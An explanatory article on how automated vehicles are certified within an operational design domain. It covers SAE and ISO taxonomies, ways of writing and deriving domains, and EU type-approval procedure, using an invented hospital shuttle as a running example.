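# Certifying AI systems within a bounded operating domain

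## What does it mean to certify an AI system within a domain?

Certifying an AI system within a domain means establishing that it is acceptably safe under stated conditions and letting it act only under those conditions. For example, a driverless shuttle may have permission to carry passengers along one fixed route, in daylight and at low speed. Its certification does not require evidence that it could handle a motorway at night, because it will not be used there. Much of the vocabulary for this kind of certification comes from road vehicles, where makers and regulators have had to agree on exactly what counts as a stated condition.

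The central term is the operational design domain, or ODD, which became standard through the classification of driving automation by SAE International, an engineering society that writes standards for the vehicle industry. SAE's *J3016* (2021) defines an ODD as the "operating conditions under which" a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". These may concern the weather and other surroundings, the place, the time of day, and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that drives only inside a military base, only by day, and at no more than 25 mph. Another is a truck that collects parts at a seaport and takes them along a prescribed route to a distribution centre 30 miles away. In the *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, a standards body for vehicle testing and simulation, the ODD of a low-speed shuttle may include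 pedestrians and cyclists on set urban routes, while that of a motorway system may include only a four-lane divided motorway in dry conditions. Neither domain contains the other, so a system's fitness for one does not establish its fitness for the other.

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) is fairly young. The first edition of SAE International's standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014), used "driving mode" instead, meaning a type of driving such as merging onto an expressway or crawling through a traffic jam. The 2016 revision, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, made ODD the preferred term for many of the same uses. By 2021 SAE was advising against using "driving mode" to describe an ODD because it is imprecise and leaves out many of the conditions that matter. For example, driving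 in a traffic jam is the same mode in fog as in sunshine, but a camera-based system may manage it only in sunshine.

The maker sets one ODD for each feature. An ODD may include many variables, and the feature works as designed only when every variable is within its limits. If the ODD requires lane markings and they have worn away, the feature is outside its ODD even when the road and weather are within limits. A separate standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), covers how to list these variables. An ODD is not a reliable measure of what a system can do. SAE International notes in a footnote that a maker may also set the limits for business reasons, such as expected revenue or risk management.

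### Levels of automation

SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5, by how the work is split between person and machine. At Levels 1 and 2, the system helps with steering, speed or both while a human driver supervises. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task while it is engaged, and SAE calls it an automated driving system (ADS). A Level 3 system still needs a person who is ready to take over on request. If a Level 4 system fails or reaches the edge of its operational design domain (ODD) and nobody takes over, it must bring the vehicle to a stable, stopped state, called a "minimal risk condition", without relying on a person.

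A Level 4 driving system operates only within its operational design domain (ODD). A Level 5 system has no ODD restrictions and can drive anywhere in its region of the world, under all road conditions that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage. It would still pull over and wait in a white-out snowstorm or on a flooded road, but its design would not restrict it to particular weather, times of day or places within that region.

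A system at a lower automation level can be harder to build than one at a higher level. SAE International points out that people movers and airport shuttles on enclosed courses have run at Level 4 for decades, because barriers keep everything unexpected off the track. A Level 3 system that drives on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, is harder to build. A regulator therefore learns little from "Level 4" alone, and a description of a system needs both its level and its ODD. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) examined how users, manufacturers and policymakers use the classification. They found a gap between what it offers and what those groups understand and need, but concluded that a clearly better one would be hard to devise.

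### Four sets of conditions

An ODD describes the conditions a system is designed to operate in. People often use it as if it also described where the system has been tested, where it may legally operate, or what conditions it will actually encounter. Any of these four sets of conditions can differ from the others.

Suppose a manufacturer designs a shuttle to run in a town centre by day, in dry weather or moderate rain. The team tests it during a dry spring, so nine-tenths of the test hours are dry. The town council allows the shuttle on twelve streets, except on market days. In November, a water main bursts under one of those streets, and a repair crew blocks half the road with cones.

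Rain is inside this shuttle's operational design domain (ODD), but there is little evidence of how it performs in rain, so someone who took the ODD for a record of testing would trust the shuttle too much on a wet day. The council's permit is narrower than the design, but a permit can also be wider. A law that admits automated vehicles to all public roads doesn't make any of them more capable, and their design limits still apply. The shuttle also encounters the burst main, which no one designed for, tested or considered when granting the permit.

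SAE's rules allow some flexibility about when a system has left its ODD. Level 3 and 4 systems must monitor their own ODD limits and refuse to operate outside them, but some conditions change quickly. SAE gives the example of a highway system whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the system continues by using its map and the vehicle ahead until they reappear. When the lines later fade for longer, the system asks the person on board to take over. SAE does not necessarily count a brief change like the first as an exit from the ODD, because the ADS determines when a change calls for a fallback. This is sensible engineering, since stopping at every worn patch of paint would make the car impractical, but it means that where the boundary lies at a given moment depends partly on the software being certified.

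A system can also meet situations inside its domain that it cannot handle alone. In another of SAE's examples, a Level 4 vehicle encounters unannounced roadworks within its ODD, cannot find a way around them, and receives a new path from a remote human assistant.

### Who vouches for the system

Under type approval, an authority examines a type of vehicle before sale and certifies that it meets set requirements. The maker can then sell every vehicle built to that type. The European Union uses type approval for all new vehicles, and its system includes regulations made under a 1958 United Nations agreement, as the European Commission (2025) explained in a legislative proposal. Countries in that agreement recognise one another's approvals, so one certificate can allow sales in many countries. A draft regulation on automated driving systems, which the United Nations (2026) circulated on 30 July,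 would extend this arrangement to driverless vehicles. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months.

Under self-certification, the maker declares that the vehicle meets the requirements and sells it without waiting for a certificate. The authority acts afterwards, by testing samples, investigating crashes and ordering recalls. The United States is the best-known example. The requirements can be just as strict as under type approval. The vehicle-security firm AUTOCRYPT, in *The UN GTR for ADS*, describes a companion UN regulation under a separate 1998 agreement, which countries can apply through either self-certification or their own type approval. Type approval differs in that at least one outside body examines the maker's claims, including those about the domain, before the vehicle reaches the public.

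For automated driving, both routes increasingly involve examining a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. O'Malley's Arizona State University thesis describes it as an evidence-based justification of the developer's assertion that the vehicle is safe on open roads. A maker can test brakes by measuring stopping distance, but even a modest ODD contains more situations than anyone could stage, so the maker has to argue from tested situations to untested ones. The UN's new rules take this approach. Japan's representative told the forum responsible that the drafts rely more on the maker's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs. The evidence is to come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. *A New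 Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, calls the safety case the "organizing mechanism" by which a maker shows that it has found and reduced the hazards and validated the system for its "intended scope". The forum approved the rules in June, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) described them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving.

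### A conditional claim

"Intended scope" carries a lot of weight in that description. A certificate for a domain is a conditional claim: *if* the conditions hold, the risk is acceptable. Passengers and pedestrians, however, bear the risk whether or not the conditions hold. The relation between the two is a piece of elementary probability. Over any hour of operation,

P(harm) = P(harm | inside) × P(inside) + P(harm | outside) × P(outside)

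where "inside" and "outside" mean inside and outside the ODD, and the upright bar means "given that the system is".

Suppose, with figures invented for the purpose, that a system causes harm once per million hours inside its domain and once per thousand hours outside it, and that it spends 0.1% of its time outside. That is 3.6 seconds in each hour. The inside term comes to 0.999 per million hours. The outside term is one in a thousand times one in a thousand, or 1 per million hours. The total is about 2 per million, so excursions that fill a thousandth of the time have doubled the risk. The result is very sensitive to that fraction:

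| Share of time outside | Harm arising inside, per million hours | Harm arising outside, per million hours | Total, per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 |

In the middle row, perfecting the system inside its domain would only reduce the total from 2 to 1. To lower it further, the maker would have to reduce the time the system spends outside its domain or make that time less dangerous.

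Even when everything works, a system will usually spend some time outside its domain. ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the joint edition of J3016, allows an automated driving system to operate temporarily outside its operational design domain while it performs its fallback. For example, a vehicle caught by sudden fog has to drive through some of it to reach the hard shoulder.

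For this reason, a safety case that covered only operation inside the domain would be incomplete. Guidance on autonomous systems from the University of York calls for a demonstration that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing over to a human driver or by achieving a minimal risk condition. The first of these corresponds to the inside rate in the formula. The other two largely determine how long an excursion lasts and how much harm it causes.

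The York guidance adds that where a maker cannot show enough safety within the defined conditions, it may need to restrict them further. This is reasonable advice, but narrowing a domain makes people safer only if the vehicle then behaves differently or goes to different places. Suppose that half of the harm inside the domain happens in rain, and that it rains for a tenth of the hours. If the maker removes rain from the ODD, the inside rate, on which the certificate rests, falls from 1 to about 0.56 per million hours. But if the vehicle still drives in the rain as before, because it can't tell that it is raining or because nobody keeps it in the depot, the same harm is now counted outside the domain and the total is unchanged.

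The share of time a system spends outside its operational design domain (ODD) depends on where it operates as well as on the system itself. A shuttle that must avoid rain will leave its ODD more often in Bergen than in Phoenix, even with the same software and safety case.

Much therefore depends on how a maker writes down the operating conditions, what an authority checks, and what the machine does when it reaches the limits of those conditions. Whether it is wise to confine AI decisions in this way is a separate question, since a limit that prevents harm can also keep a useful system from people who need it, or give false comfort about the time spent outside the limit. Moral judgement raises a harder question. A sensor can at least try to detect rain and road type, but a choice between two people's safety can arise on a quiet street at noon, well inside any ODD yet written. It is not obvious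 that a limit on setting could ever keep a system away from such choices, or that a "moral operational design domain", which would list the morally loaded situations in which a system may act, could work for ethics as an ODD does for weather.

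## How is an operating domain written down?

An ODD usually begins as a checklist. The maker takes a standard vocabulary of road, weather and traffic conditions, picks the ones that matter for its vehicle, and marks each as inside or outside the domain. The main international vocabulary is ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), written for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. Its forerunner was a British specification, PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, by Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick (2020). PAS 1883 used the same top-level classes but set no rules for phrasing a definition. ISO 34503 added those rules, and the British Standards Institution (BSI) has since turned PAS 1883 into a free guide to ISO 34503, *PAS 1883:2025* (2025).

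### Classes and attributes

ISO sorts conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery is everything that stays in one place: zones, drivable areas, junctions, and permanent or temporary structures. Traffic lights and drawbridges count as scenery because they stay in place, even though a light changes colour and a drawbridge opens. Zones are areas with a special feature, and Khastgir includes school zones and streets where tall buildings block the positioning signal. Drivable areas get the most detail, with separate headings for the type of road, its geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface. The term is broader than "road" because many low-speed shuttles run on footpaths or in spaces they share with pedestrians.

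Environmental conditions are air temperature, wind, rain, snow, particles in the air, light and connectivity. A lost data link can stop a shuttle that depends on a control room, just as a snowstorm can. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself, including its speed.

All of these are standing conditions. What people do within them is part of what ISO calls a scenario. The ODD covers the presence of cyclists on a street, while a cyclist who swerves in front of the shuttle is part of a scenario. *First principles for the definition of the ODD* (2022), from DGITM, the French transport ministry's road directorate, defends this division. If an ODD listed the hazards a system could handle, a driver would have to know that list in detail to predict when the system might hand back control, and no driver is likely to manage that. A precise list would also reveal what the sensors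 can detect, which manufacturers keep as a trade secret. Under this division, a maker who includes cyclists in the ODD also includes careless cyclists.

ISO also defines a target operational domain, the conditions in the place where a system will work. A town council buying a shuttle service could write one and compare it with the ODD each bidder offers. The standard is not quite consistent about which should be larger. One passage states that the target domain is often wider, and another that the ODD can generally be expected to cover all of it. Probably the first passage describes what happens in practice and the second describes what a buyer would like.

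### How a statement works

ISO provides for statements that include a condition, statements that exclude one, and conditional statements. The basic grammar is small. In *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024), a statement has the form

A ⋈ d

where A is an attribute, d is a value, and ⋈ stands for a relation such as "equals" or "is less than". "Road type = motorway" is a statement, and so is "speed < 60 km/h". A negation sign in front turns an inclusion into an exclusion. Attributes take their values at a particular time and place, so a vehicle can meet a statement at one end of a bridge and break it at the other.

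A computer can check statements of this kind. ASAM compares an ODD to a database query that runs over every possible situation and returns the ones inside the domain. Its concept paper proposes keywords such as SUITABLE and UNSUITABLE, which an author can qualify with EXCEPT WHEN. The finished standard, ASAM's *OpenODD* (2025), lets an author write an ODD as a spreadsheet or as code and convert between the two.

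Under ISO's standard, an operating domain that names a broad attribute also includes all the narrower ones that the standard lists beneath it. The draft that ISO (2022) circulated for comment gives the example of a system that can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm per hour. Its maker has to specify light rain, because "rainfall" alone would also include heavier rain.

### An example: the hospital shuttle

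Suppose a town wants a driverless electric shuttle between its railway station and its hospital. The shuttle carries eight passengers along a fixed 2.4 km route, and staff monitor it remotely from a control room. The route, the vehicle and all the limits below are invented.

| Class | Attribute | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zone | The mapped route | Anywhere else |
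| Scenery | Road type | Streets with a 30 km/h limit; the paved square at the hospital entrance | All other roads |
| Scenery | Surface | Dry or wet asphalt and paving | Standing water, snow |
| Scenery | Junctions | The route's two junctions with traffic lights | Roundabouts |
| Scenery | Temporary structures | None | Roadworks |
| Environment | Air temperature | 3 °C or more | Below 3 °C |
| Environment | Wind | Gusts up to 15 m/s | Stronger gusts |
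| Environment | Rain | Up to 2.5 mm/h; up to 7.6 mm/h if the shuttle keeps to 12 km/h | More than 7.6 mm/h |
| Environment | Snowfall | None | Any |
| Environment | Visibility | 100 m or more | Less than 100 m |
| Environment | Light | Daylight of at least 1,000 lux | Anything darker |
| Environment | Connectivity | Working link to the control room | Link lost for over 2 seconds |
| Dynamic | Other road users | Cars, vans, buses, cyclists, pedestrians | Horse riders |
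| Dynamic | The shuttle | Speed up to 20 km/h | Any higher speed |

Default: whatever the table does not mention is forbidden.

The temperature row is there to guard against ice. The shuttle's sensors can't reliably tell black ice from a wet road, so the maker uses air temperature, which they can measure, as a stand-in. This keeps the shuttle in its depot on many cold mornings when the road is dry.

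### Conditions that nobody listed

In November, wet leaves make the asphalt along the route slippery, but the table has no entry for leaves. If conditions missing from the table are forbidden by default, which ASAM calls a restrictive definition, a leaf-covered street is outside the domain and the shuttle should not drive there. If they are permitted by default, which is a permissive definition, the street is inside the domain, and the maker has claimed, perhaps without anyone having thought about it, that the shuttle can brake safely on wet leaves.

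ASAM illustrates the difference with a blank ODD, which admits everything in the vocabulary if it is permissive and nothing if it is restrictive. ASAM also gives the example of a permissive definition whose author forgets to mention lane width. It would admit a lane 1.5 m wide, which is probably too narrow for a vehicle of ordinary size. According to *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), OpenODD lets an author set the default for the whole definition or for individual attributes. The shuttle's maker might, for example, forbid unlisted road surfaces but permit unlisted types of street lamp.

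For a safety case, "forbidden" looks like the better general rule. If a condition is forgotten, the town has to cancel a trip, whereas under the other default a passenger could be injured. But a restrictive definition is laborious to write, because the writer has to name everything the vehicle may meet. People are therefore tempted to take shortcuts, such as naming a broad attribute and allowing everything beneath it, or relying on preset values. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, built a restrictive, machine-readable template on ISO's vocabulary, using a configuration language from Apple. In their example, the lane width is 2.7 m unless the writer changes it, and the software rejects widths outside 2.7 to 3.2 m. The direction of travel has no preset, so the writer has to choose left or right. Presets save time and prevent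 slips, but each one also permits something that nobody on the project may have considered. Skoglund and colleagues recommend setting the safety-critical values explicitly.

A restrictive default bans every unlisted condition, but the ban takes effect only when a person or sensor notices the condition. It works well for an attribute that the vocabulary contains but the author left out, such as snowfall, because the software can measure snowfall, find no permission for it and stop. But if neither the vocabulary nor the shuttle's software has a category for leaves, and nobody notices them, the shuttle will drive down a leaf-covered street as long as the rain, temperature and light are within the table's limits, even though the written domain forbids it. In that case the restrictive default still determines what the maker promised, which may matter a great deal in court, but the shuttle behaves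 exactly as it would under a permissive default.

### China's "allowed" and "not allowed"

China has tied the written list more closely to what the system can recognise. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 45312-2025* (2025) was issued and came into force on 28 February 2025. The maker must mark every element of the system's "operational design condition" (ODC) as "allowed" or "not allowed". If an element is allowed, the system must be able to identify it and carry on with the whole driving task. If it is not allowed, the system must identify it and respond sensibly, whether the element prevents the system from starting or forces it to stop automated driving.

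The system must also be able to identify every element in the ODC continuously, so a maker that wants to allow potholes up to a certain size has to build a vehicle that can judge their size. The vocabulary is detailed enough to distinguish cracks, ruts, subsidence and loose material, and its examples of road coverings include mud, ice, oil and leaves. A maker working through this list would at least have come across the shuttle's November problem.

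An ODC also covers the people in the vehicle and the vehicle's own state. *自动驾驶汽车的设计运行条件具体指什么？* (车圈寻访社, 2026), a self-published explainer on the Chinese portal Sina, gives as examples the driver's attention, posture and seat belt, the vehicle's speed range, and the health of its sensors and maps. Better evidence comes from OpenODC, an independent project that encodes the Chinese standard in machine-readable form, which maps outside conditions to clause 6.2 and the driver to clause 6.3. ISO uses the same term in an annex to ISO 34503 for an ODD extended to aspects inside the vehicle. But the annex is only informative, and the 2022 draft of ISO's standard kept the roles of driver and dispatcher out of the ODD itself.

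The addition would be worthwhile for the hospital shuttle, because an emergency stop from 20 km/h may only annoy a seated passenger but can throw a standing one to the floor. An ODC could require passengers to be seated and forbid trips with a failed sensor. The shuttle could then be inside its ODD, on the right street in good weather, and still not be allowed to move.

According to the explainer, the maker must declare a position on every condition the standard lists. The standard itself is looser, because a note allows an ODC to cover only some of the elements, at any level of detail. A maker could therefore omit road coverings, and leaves would then carry neither word.

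### Deriving the domain from data

All of these methods begin with people thinking about conditions. In January 2026, Christensen, Köster and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center proposed starting from records of operation instead, in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*. They argue that experts can often give the range of a single parameter but can hardly ever write down in advance the ways that many parameters affect one another.

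The input is a set of recorded conditions. For the shuttle, each record might hold the rainfall, temperature, visibility and speed at one moment, which makes it a point in a four-dimensional space. The developers label the records that belong in the domain and, if they have any, records that definitely do not. They set some of the in-domain records aside for later. Each remaining in-domain record becomes the centre of a smooth hill, called a kernel, whose height is 1 at the recorded point and falls towards 0 with distance. Records with close neighbours get wide hills and isolated records get narrow ones, so a single unusual observation does not extend the domain very far.

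To judge a new condition x, the method reads the height of every hill at x, written α₁(x), α₂(x) and so on up to the last record N, and combines them:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If just two hills reach the new condition, with heights of 0.6 and 0.5, its score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Several moderately close records can therefore give a condition a high score even if none of them would alone. Any condition can be scored this way, and it counts as inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. The developers choose how often they will accept wrongly excluding an ordinary condition, say 10% of the time, and use the records they set aside to find the threshold that achieves that rate. If a point they labelled as forbidden scores too high, the algorithm narrows the hill that contributes most to its score and repeats this until every such point scores below a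 set limit.

Christensen and colleagues first tried the kernel method on artificial domains whose true shape they knew. They compared it with several standard techniques, including the convex hull, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the points. A hull does badly when the true domain is bent. On a banana-shaped domain, the hull's overlap with the true domain was 0.338 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.775 for the kernel method. More sophisticated statistical methods did about as well as the kernel method, and slightly better on some shapes. The kernel method's main advantage, which would matter to a certifier, is that the same records give the same domain regardless of the order in which they arrive.

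The realistic test used an aircraft collision-avoidance system that is still in development. The team had 622,110 recorded states for the system's vertical part and 385,925 for its horizontal part. Experts had already set the permitted ranges, so the team could check the method's results against them. The team generated a million test conditions for each part. Of the conditions that the method placed inside the domain, more than 99% belonged there, at every threshold tried. Accepting every condition would have been right only 79% of the time for the vertical part and 74% for the horizontal. But with the threshold set for 10% wrongful exclusions, the method recognised only 59% of the permitted vertical conditions and 46% of the permitted horizontal ones, because the recorded states did not cover large parts of the permitted ranges.

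For a safety case, these errors are preferable to the opposite ones, because a domain that is too large can lead to deaths, while one that is too small reduces service. To test whether the method would wrongly fill a hole in the domain, the team declared one region of the vertical data forbidden and checked points inside it. The convex hull admitted 54.7% of them. The kernel method admitted 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% once it had examples of forbidden points.

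Christensen and colleagues raise the largest objection themselves, which is that the derived domain shows where the data are dense, not where operation is safe. If the human drivers in the shuttle's trial habitually passed too close to people in the hospital square, that combination of speed and crowding would fall well inside the domain. The domain would also leave out safe conditions that the drivers never met. The team checked the method only on data from the same sources as the records it learned from, so it is unknown how the method would perform if the setting changed. They offer it as one piece of evidence within a safety case, to use alongside exclusions that experts write by hand.

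### Why every description is incomplete

Some gaps come from vague words. "Heavy rain" means different things to a meteorologist and a passenger, so ASAM suggests replacing it with numbers, for example more than 5 mm per hour in drops more than 1 mm across. This definition is clear, but it is only a local convention, and another maker could draw the line at 10 mm per hour. The maker also has to specify the period and place of measurement. Six millimetres of rain in an hour is within the shuttle's limit of 7.6 mm per hour, but if it all falls in the first five minutes, the shuttle is driving through rain at 72 mm per hour. The draft of ISO's standard allows a boundary with a time in it, such as no more than two minutes of heavy rain, and BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain* promises detailed examples of how wind and rain vary over space and time.

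ASAM also requires every situation, however fuzzy, to be classified as inside or outside the domain. Rain of 7.5 mm per hour is hardly safer than rain of 7.7, so any cutoff is partly arbitrary, but it is still useful because people can check it and argue about it. The kernel method gives a smoother score but also needs a threshold. Christensen and colleagues suggest using the score to warn an operator before the system crosses that threshold.

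The limit on one attribute can also depend on the value of another. If the shuttle's table had only separate limits for speed and rain, the permitted combinations would form a 20 km/h by 7.6 mm/h rectangle on a graph. The conditional rule in the rain row removes 27% of that rectangle, the part where the shuttle would be going faster than 12 km/h in more than 2.5 mm/h of rain. ISO's draft has a similar rule that allows a system to drive at up to 70 km/h in the dry and 40 km/h in rain. Khastgir's earlier version had the same two numbers in miles per hour, which suggests they were meant only as an illustration. The Chinese standard lets a maker record such links as "associations" between elements.

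These devices work only for interactions that someone has thought of. The shuttle's fourteen attributes form 91 pairs, and the table links only one. Low sun is within the limit for light and a wet street is within the limit for surface, but together they can dazzle a camera. Data-derived domains have an advantage here, because a combination that never occurs in the records gets a low score even if nobody wrote a rule about it. The advantage shrinks as the number of attributes grows and the records become sparser. In a test with sparse data and five dimensions, the size of the derived domain depended heavily on one technical setting unless the team recalibrated the threshold.

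The hardest gap is an attribute missing from the vocabulary itself. ISO lets users add attributes, and under the 2022 draft they must justify each addition, put it in the right place in the hierarchy and give an objective way to measure it. ASAM accepts that no vocabulary can be exhaustive and asks for completeness only relative to the vocabulary in use, meaning that every attribute in it must get a verdict. Data do not solve this, because people choose what to record. If the shuttle's logs have no column for leaves, they won't distinguish a leafy day from a clean one.

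This gap is harder to close when a system must be able to observe every attribute in its ODD, a rule that DGITM favours and the Chinese standard imposes. The rule is sensible, because a machine can't be relied on to respect a limit it can't detect. But if followed strictly, it also keeps every condition the machine can't detect out of the document. A stand-in such as the shuttle's temperature limit can sometimes cover one of these conditions, but only if somebody knows the machine can't detect it and something measurable tends to occur with it.

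ISO concedes that in practice no ODD will cover every attribute or occurrence in the place where a system works. It concludes that the boundary must be objective and that the system needs a fallback manoeuvre for when it crosses that boundary. On the leaf-covered street, the fallback can help only if the danger shows up in something the shuttle measures, such as wheel slip.

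## How does an authority certify a vehicle within its declared domain?

The European Union, for example, has had an approval procedure for driverless vehicles since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which the Commission amended in March 2026, sets the rules. They cover vehicles that work within a predefined area, vehicles that run between two fixed points ("hub-to-hub"), and cars that park themselves. The shuttle between the railway station and the hospital is hub-to-hub, so its maker could apply for approval.

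### What the maker files

The maker sets the ODD, though the authority can refuse the application. The rules fix part of the ODD's content by requiring the system to recognise rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, road and lane markings, the category of road and, where applicable, the geographical area. The shuttle's table has no row for lane markings or time of day, so its maker would have to add both.

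The application has three parts. The first is a short information document that describes the system, beginning with its ODD, and becomes part of the approval. The second is a longer package that explains how the system works, including the working range of every input and what happens near the limits of the ODD. The third contains the hazard analysis and other confidential material, the most detailed part of the safety argument. It stays with the maker and inspectors read it there, so the authority need not keep a copy.

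The maker has to affirm that the vehicle is free of "unreasonable risk", which the regulation defines as a higher risk to the people in the vehicle and other road users than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. The benchmark therefore gets stricter as the domain gets easier. Someone who drives a minibus at 20 km/h in daylight on a familiar route is very unlikely to kill anyone, and a shuttle limited to those conditions has to be at least as safe as that driver, not just as safe as the average motorist on all roads at all hours.

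Nobody has useful crash statistics for a single 2.4 km route. A footnote in the regulation instead gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. The maker may use another measure if it can justify the choice.

The comparison has to hold both for the vehicle's operation overall and for each safety-relevant scenario. Suppose the shuttle almost never runs into the vehicle ahead but hits cyclists at one junction more often than human drivers do. It should fail even if its total risk is lower than a minibus's. Requiring safety in each scenario protects people whose higher risk an average would hide, but meeting that requirement is much harder to prove because each scenario supplies only a fraction of the evidence.

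### From the domain to scenarios

The regulation contains a minimum set of scenarios, and the maker has to generate the rest from the ODD. Engineers list what the domain contains, such as cyclists, and what each element might do, such as ride in the lane or cross outside a crossing. They match each event with the vehicle's response, such as yielding or stopping, and then specify values such as the cyclist's speed, the distance to the cyclist and the light level. They also write critical versions of ordinary events, such as a cyclist who appears against low sun, and versions in which part of the system fails.

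DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024) sets the goal of covering the "widest possible range of reasonably foreseeable situations" within the ODD. That range depends on what counts as foreseeable. Wet leaves in November surely do, so this step gives the maker and the authority another chance to catch a hazard that the ODD's vocabulary missed. The European Commission adds that the values used in critical scenarios should not be limited to those already observed in databases.

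Some of the requirements are quite exact. If a car cuts in front of the shuttle, the shuttle must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision, at the moment the car is 30 cm into its lane, is greater than

v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the difference in speed, β is the braking the vehicle can use, ρ is the time it takes to start braking and τ is the time it takes to reach full braking. For a vehicle with standing or unbelted passengers, the regulation sets β at 2.4 m/s² to avoid throwing them about, with ρ at 0.1 seconds and τ at 0.12 seconds. If the shuttle is travelling 20 km/h (5.56 m/s) faster than the car, the threshold is 1.16 + 0.1 + 0.06 = 1.32 seconds. For a vehicle whose passengers all wear seat belts, β is 6 m/s² and the threshold falls to 0.71 seconds. The duty applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in.

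These thresholds apply in all weather, so they indirectly limit the ODD. A vehicle cannot brake at 6 m/s² on an icy road, so a maker whose vehicle needs that much braking effectively has to exclude ice from the ODD. A vehicle must also cut its speed by at least 20 km/h before hitting a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstacle. Since the shuttle never exceeds 20 km/h, it must stop before reaching the pedestrian.

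### What the authority checks

The authority assesses the maker's work through "spot checks" rather than repeating it. These checks establish that the safety argument is understandable and logical, that the vehicle implements it, and that the maker's validation plans are robust and complete. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval of Automated Driving* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), voluntary guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a division of labour in which the maker supplies evidence from different testing tools, and the authority examines its coverage, suitability and robustness, samples it, and runs some tests of its own.

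Spot checks are much better at exposing a careless maker than at finding a careful maker's rare mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that the shuttle's file contains 1,000 scenario results and the authority re-examines 50 of them at random. If 100 of the results are wrong, the authority will almost certainly find at least one. If only ten are wrong, it has about a 40% chance. A skilled assessor would improve these odds by looking first where errors are likely, and the regulation requires assessors to be competent in the main safety standards for vehicle electronics and software.

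The authority also audits the maker's safety management system, which is the processes, training and tools the company uses to manage safety from design to retirement. The maker needs a certificate for this system before it can get an approval. The certificate lasts up to three years, and the authority can withdraw it if it finds serious failings that the maker does not promptly fix. The audit makes the rest of the file more believable, but it is evidence about the company, and a well-run company can still build a shuttle that fails to detect cyclists.

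The authority must then conduct or witness a minimum set of tests, on a track and on real roads, and may not rely on simulation alone. For the shuttle, these would include at least five minutes of lane keeping, a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h, a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h, and an object such as a fallen bicycle in the lane. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, position and other parameters. It can also induce faults and push the vehicle to the limits of its ODD, to check whether it detects them and stops safely.

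The authority leaves scenarios outside the ODD out of its tests. The shuttle's table excludes roundabouts, so nobody tests the shuttle on one. This is reasonable if the shuttle will never meet a roundabout, which the town can ensure on a fixed route. The table also excludes roadworks, but they can appear on the route overnight, so dropping the test for driving through them makes the test for detecting them more important.

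The maker must show "to the satisfaction of the type-approval authority" that the vehicle can handle conditions that are inside the ODD but that nobody has tested. Much of the evidence comes from simulation. The maker has to show that its simulator reproduces physical results, and the assessment of the simulator sets the range of conditions in which its results count. If the maker has compared simulated and real braking only on dry asphalt, its simulated wet-weather runs provide little evidence. The authority may not substitute its own judgement for the maker's on the expertise of the simulation team.

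If the authority is satisfied, it accepts the remaining risk for entry into service and issues the approval, with the test results and an operating manual attached. The maker stays responsible for safety over the vehicle's lifetime and must collect and report incident data. Member states still control where and how such vehicles may operate on their roads, so the shuttle also needs the town's or the country's permission.

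### The amendment for automated parking

Until recently, authorities in the EU could approve complete driverless vehicles only in small series of at most 1,500 registrations per vehicle type each year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step toward lifting this cap, starting with automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space. The cap still applies to the hospital shuttle.

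The parking rules show how a narrow domain allows stricter requirements. The vehicle may not exceed 30 km/h, which makes its task easier, so it must avoid *all* collisions with road users or obstacles in its path, without the exceptions based on time-to-collision thresholds. The maker declares the smallest person the system can detect, and testers place an object of that size in awkward spots, such as behind a curve, just past the top of a ramp or in the middle of a parking space. The car must stop before the object and continue once the testers remove it.

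An absolute duty like this is practical at walking pace in a car park but probably not on an open road. The test depends heavily on what the maker declares. If the maker declares a "smallest relevant object" the size of a six-year-old, the standard test includes nothing as small as a toddler, although the authority can ask for more. The amendment also makes the maker responsible for compliance whatever third parties do, which matters when a car relies on the car park's own cameras.

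### The UN rules of June 2026

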